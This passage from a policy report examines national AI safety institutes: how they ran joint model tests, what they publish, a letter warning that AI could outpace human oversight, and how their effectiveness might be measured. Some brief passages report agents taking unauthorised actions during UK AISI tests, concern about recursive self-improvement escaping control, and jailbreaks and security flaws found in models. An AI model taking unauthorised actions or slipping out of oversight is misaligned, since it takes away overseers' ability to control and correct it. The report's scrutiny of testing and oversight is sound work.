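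Agents were also harder to judge than chat. The two AI judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of the tasks, depending on the judge and language, and were generally least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili.

In the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the European AI Office changed one setting at a time. The choice of test had the largest effect, since Cybench was much harder for both models than the other test, Intercode. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes, and ten attempts per task gave little more certainty than five. Raising the "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is, made one of the two models perform worse. On Intercode, each model solved about half of the tasks on some attempts but not others, so a single attempt could easily have misled the testers.

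These findings could save a small institute money, because it can often halve the number of attempts and still learn nearly as much. The token limit needs more care. Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models may make better use of a higher limit, and today's agents can work for far longer than those tested. A few trial runs with a new model would show whether the old limit is still high enough.

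### Who ran the models

The countries that led each exercise also ran the models. Australia ran some tests of its own in the second and third exercises, and France, South Korea and the European AI Office did so in the third. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them.

Kenya still contributed more over time. It checked Swahili answers in the second exercise and wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and under its own scoring rules. Adan and colleagues describe a Kenyan institute with a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, so Kenya has more in place than the lack of a founding announcement suggests.

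Public records cannot show whether Kenya and Canada chose this division of work. Canada is a rich country, so money is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The second exercise needed only a modest amount of computing, about 1,400 chat answers for each fully translated language, from models anyone could download. The drawback of the division is that the Kenyan team was well placed to notice that the judges were unreliable in Swahili but had little say over how the judges worked.

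Before joining an exercise, a small institute should ask for these terms in writing:

- direct access to at least one of the models;
- responsibility for one group of tasks, including the scoring;
- the right to keep and reuse the data and tools;
- the right to publish its own findings.

### What partners cannot share

None of the three exercises tested a model before its release. An agreement with a developer usually covers one institute, which cannot share access to the model or pass on confidential results without the developer's consent. In a new agreement, an institute could ask for permission to send a short summary of its results to named partners. Developers may find that easier to accept than giving ten governments access to the model.

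Some test material is too dangerous to share widely. In a post for the network's July 2026 meeting, Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, but would withhold sensitive chemical, biological and cyber datasets and details of successful jailbreaks. Without this material, partners would have to trust results they could not reproduce. Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States exchange intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, so they can probably share more with each other than with Kenya or Japan. Even close allies limit what they share, as the American request to keep new models from British testers showed.

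The members also have different legal roles. A company might hesitate to let the UK AISI share a finding with a group that includes its European regulator, the Commission. The members could promise to use shared findings only for research, but the Commission would find it hard to ignore evidence of a serious breach.

The network has no power of its own to demand access to a model, delay its release or make a member take part. The United States, which had hosted the network's launch, stayed out of the July 2025 exercise. Voluntary promises between governments have also gone unmet. In Seoul, governments and companies agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. CFG expected them to confirm these at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the summit ended without any.

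### The British offer and the G20

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he was opening up the UK AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. His office's announcement does not specify which countries qualify, who pays or what help is on offer. The institute could easily provide training and advice on test design. Results from unreleased models would be more useful, but to share them the institute would need the developers' consent and probably the US government's tolerance.

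Staff time is another constraint. If the institute lent five specialists to each of the other nine network members, it would give up 45 of its 100 or so technical staff. Running a few shared courses and publishing more of its test material would reach more countries and take less staff time.

Burnham also wants the G20, which the United Kingdom will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Besides independent checks on developers, it would cover three other aims:

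- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The UK AISI is to publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026.

The G20 includes countries that are not in the network, among them China, India, Brazil and Germany. China matters most, because its companies make the best open-weight models. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so a G20 compact would still depend on national laws or on companies' goodwill.

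Governments are more likely to agree on standards for measurement than on limits on what developers may release. They could agree that every test result should be published with the prompt, the token limit, the number of attempts and how often people checked the AI judge. No country would have to give up any power, and readers could see why two institutes had given the same model different scores.

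## Publishing findings and checking whether the institute works

An institute can publish its test results, its methods, its software, summaries of results it keeps confidential, and its advice to ministers. Other testers can repeat the work if they have the methods, and challenge it if they have the full results. Readers who have only a summary must trust the institute, but a developer may not allow it to publish more.

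### Reasons to hold back

The best reason for secrecy is that details of a successful attack can help other attackers. Testers can usually leave out the prompts and still report the model's name, the kind of harm and how often the attack worked. They should also keep some test questions private, so that developers cannot train on them.

Claims of trade secrecy are harder for outsiders to judge. A model's abilities are commercially sensitive before launch, but much less so once customers can try it. An institute with a voluntary agreement may still need the developer's consent to publish, and a developer is more likely to refuse when the result is bad.

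Nobody can veto a report on an open-weight model, such as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the American center's 21-page report on a Chinese model. The public record may make open models look like the main danger simply because institutes can write about them freely.

Officials may write advice to ministers more cautiously if they expect it to be published, but ministers can more easily ignore advice that nobody else has seen.

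A sensible rule would be to publish each result once the developer has fixed the problem or after a set period, such as 90 days, whichever comes first. The institute could withhold dangerous details for longer. It should also report each year how many results it held back and why.

### What the UK AISI publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes a lot. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 systems and warned that safeguards were lagging behind growing risks (Werner, 2025, *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*). In less than three weeks in May and June 2026, the institute released a report on whether AI will become harder to oversee, an agreement to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, and a test in five languages of how models respond when users try to find out whether they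 are talking to an AI.

It also publishes methods on time. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised that guidance on evaluating models would come out at the institutes' July meeting, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The international network published its guidance in July.

The institute has been less open with Parliament. In 2025 Kyle promised to keep both Houses informed about its work. Yet in September 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that a July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The committee later questioned the institute.

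### The letter of 29 November 2026

The institute's most prominent advice is a four-page letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. In it, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement (recursive self-improvement).

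Their main conclusion was that, on the current course, AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they remained "highly uncertain". They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

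According to the letter, the length of the cyber tasks that AI could complete by itself had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in under five months (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). The strongest models released since then were improving faster still. An eight-month doubling time multiplies task length by about 2.8 in a year, and a five-month one by about 5.3. The institute had already published research on this trend in its own set of tests, so other researchers can examine this claim more easily than the one about companies' internal progress.

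Some press reports mixed the letter with Burnham's own remarks, making the institute's directors seem less cautious than they were. The Straits Times attributes the statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" to the letter, but according to the transcript that Byrne published, Burnham said this himself between two quotations from it. He also supplied the statistic that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

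Burnham had good reason to publish the letter because it supported what he told MPs that day. A letter that contradicted government policy would be a better test of the institute's freedom. Until the institute has a right to publish its advice, outsiders cannot know whether less convenient letters exist.

### How CAISSI went quiet

In June 2026 the Trump administration told the American center to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to unnamed sources cited in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). In May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

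The halt followed an executive order of 2 June that directed the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), one of the two agencies, would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. The center's public reports could have revealed what the new process was meant to keep secret, but the administration has not confirmed that this was the reason for the halt.

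Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 26 June. He accepted that the NSA should protect critical systems, but argued that open findings help outside researchers and had made businesses aware of security flaws in Chinese models. He asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible".

On 13 August, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the "specific justifications" for blocking the reports. He also complained that the center's latest evaluations of Chinese models left out propaganda and censorship, which the administration's AI Action Plan had told it to study. Khanna wanted a reply by 1 September, but Lutnick does not appear to have given one publicly. In November, the White House did not answer the Associated Press's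 questions about the center.

The center has still published some work. It finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July, a month after the reported halt. Later that month it published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model. In October the company Scale released DualChem, a test of chemistry risks and the first from its partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) set out the center's draft methods for measuring uplift.

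The US institute still publishes some findings, but the clearest gap is in assessments of leading American models, which are the ones most Americans use. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing these models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later refused to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

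ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency runs crash tests and publishes the data. The comparison has limits because AI test results, unlike crash data, could help someone cause harm. But a government can keep attack methods secret and still publish which models it tested and how serious the problems were. In April, for example, the British institute published how often Mythos completed a simulated attack, a figure of little use to a hacker.

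### Five measures of performance

An institute's output shows that its staff are working, but it doesn't show whether their work makes anyone safer. The table compares the UK AISI and the much smaller American center on five measures.

| Measure | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested before release | More than 30 tested in all; no separate figure for tests before release | No public total |
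| Flaws found and fixed | Dozens found; number fixed not established | Two in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, both fixed; no public total |
| Time from test to decision | Findings on Mythos published six days after its announcement | GLM-5.2 assessment finished 22 days after its release |
| Tools used by others | Inspect, used by several national institutes | Draft methods, still open for comment |
| Policy changed | Burnham cited its letter when he set out four principles for AI | No clear example established |

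Counting the models an institute has tested gives an afternoon with a chatbot the same weight as a month with a version that has no safeguards. The British figure is also a poor guide to recent work, because the institute reported "more than 30" in both December 2025 and July 2026. The count also depends on developers and foreign governments, as the White House's request in September showed. A better measure would be the share of major launches that the institute tested beforehand, and how many days it had for each.

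The figure for flaws comes from the department's 2025–26 annual report, as cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri. It does not show how serious the flaws were. Ten versions of one jailbreak could count as ten flaws or as one, and an institute that needed a high total would look for flaws that are easy to find. A falling total could mean that models are safer or that the testers have got worse. The institute should sort flaws by severity and count a flaw as fixed only after retesting the model.

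An institute's measured speed depends on the starting date used. The UK AISI had Mythos before its release, while the American center's 22 days are counted from GLM-5.2's launch, so the two figures are not a fair comparison. A published finding may also lead to no decision. The two institutes reported in July that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, and its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released the model anyway. Jade Leung, then the UK AISI's chief technology officer, told The Star in May that she worried most about how slowly governments respond compared with the pace of the technology. An institute should therefore record when it finished a test, when it told someone who could act, and when that person decided.

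Inspect is free, so some users may try it once and abandon it. Regular use by other institutes is better evidence that the software is useful. But if every tester relies on Inspect, an error in it could distort all their results in the same way.

Policy influence is the easiest measure to exaggerate. Burnham spoke the day after he received the letter, but he had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda and had since been talking to AI companies. In an April letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), ministers warned that new models could find weaknesses that once took rare expertise to find. The UK AISI had published its Mythos results that month, but Anthropic's own announcement could have prompted the same warning. Ministers may also reject good advice through no fault of the institute.

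These five measures cover only an institute's benefits, not any harm it causes. An institute should also report its own accidents, such as when agents took unauthorised actions in the UK AISI's tests in July.

### Would the developer have fixed the flaw anyway?

The hardest problem in judging an institute is that nobody can see what would have happened without it. If an institute reports a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it before launch, the institute can claim credit, but the developer's own testers might have found the flaw a day later.

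In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that the American center had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. The product was already on the market, so OpenAI's own checks before launch had missed them. This is some evidence that the center's work is useful, although someone else might have found the flaws later, perhaps only after an attacker had.

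An institute could collect such evidence routinely. Before the institute reports its findings, the developer would give a neutral third party a sealed list of the flaws it already knows about. The third party would then compare that list with the institute's findings. If the institute found 20 flaws and 12 were on the developer's list, the other 8, or 40%, would be new to the developer.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both teams missed. If the teams searched independently, the total would be about 30 × 20 ÷ 12, or 50. Together they found 38, which leaves about 12. But both teams probably find the same easy flaws first, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate, so the true number missed could be well above 12.

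The count of 8 new flaws doesn't fully measure the institute's effect, because the developer might have found 5 of them itself within a month of launch. In that case, the institute protected users from those 5 up to a month earlier. The institute could estimate how much earlier from the time the developer took to find similar flaws in previous models. A developer might also leave flaws off the sealed list to flatter the institute, so an auditor could check the list against the company's internal records. Or the developer might do less testing because it expects the institute to catch the flaws.

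Comparing tested and untested models is less reliable. For example, the UK AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before release but not Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 also went only to American organisations at first, so any difference in the two models' later problems could have several causes.

### Outside reviews and the charge of lending approval

Nobody appears to have published a full independent evaluation of either institute. The National Audit Office audits the British department's accounts, but this does not show whether a test prevented any harm. The government could commission an evaluation like the one of its public supercomputers and give the evaluators access to confidential test records.

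The nearest substitutes are opinions from informed outsiders. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the UK AISI "highly effective", and the Commons committee that asked for statutory powers also praised it. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri took their figure for vulnerabilities from the government, so their review does not independently confirm it. Transformer's article is much harsher about the United States, finding that official testing there has little influence on outcomes.

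The AI Now Institute makes a different criticism, warning that superficial checks could lead to systems being declared safe too early. Even an excellent test could mislead the public if a company mentions it in a launch announcement and readers take it for official approval. Governments can encourage the same mistake. In June, a minister sought to reassure peers in the House of Lords about national security by telling them that the UK institute had seen Mythos and Fable before release.

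The UK AISI says it does not approve models. In its 2024 description of its approach to evaluations, it said that its tests were not comprehensive and that it did not aim to designate any system as safe. Developers remained responsible for release decisions. The UK government's 2023 paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* acknowledged that the ability to build powerful systems outpaced the ability to make them safe.

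This reply is honest, but few customers will read those documents. The institute's access agreements could require any company that mentions the testing to state which version the institute saw, for how many days and for which risks, and to link to the institute's own summary. If the company launched without fixing a serious flaw the institute had found, it would also have to mention the flaw whenever it mentioned the testing.
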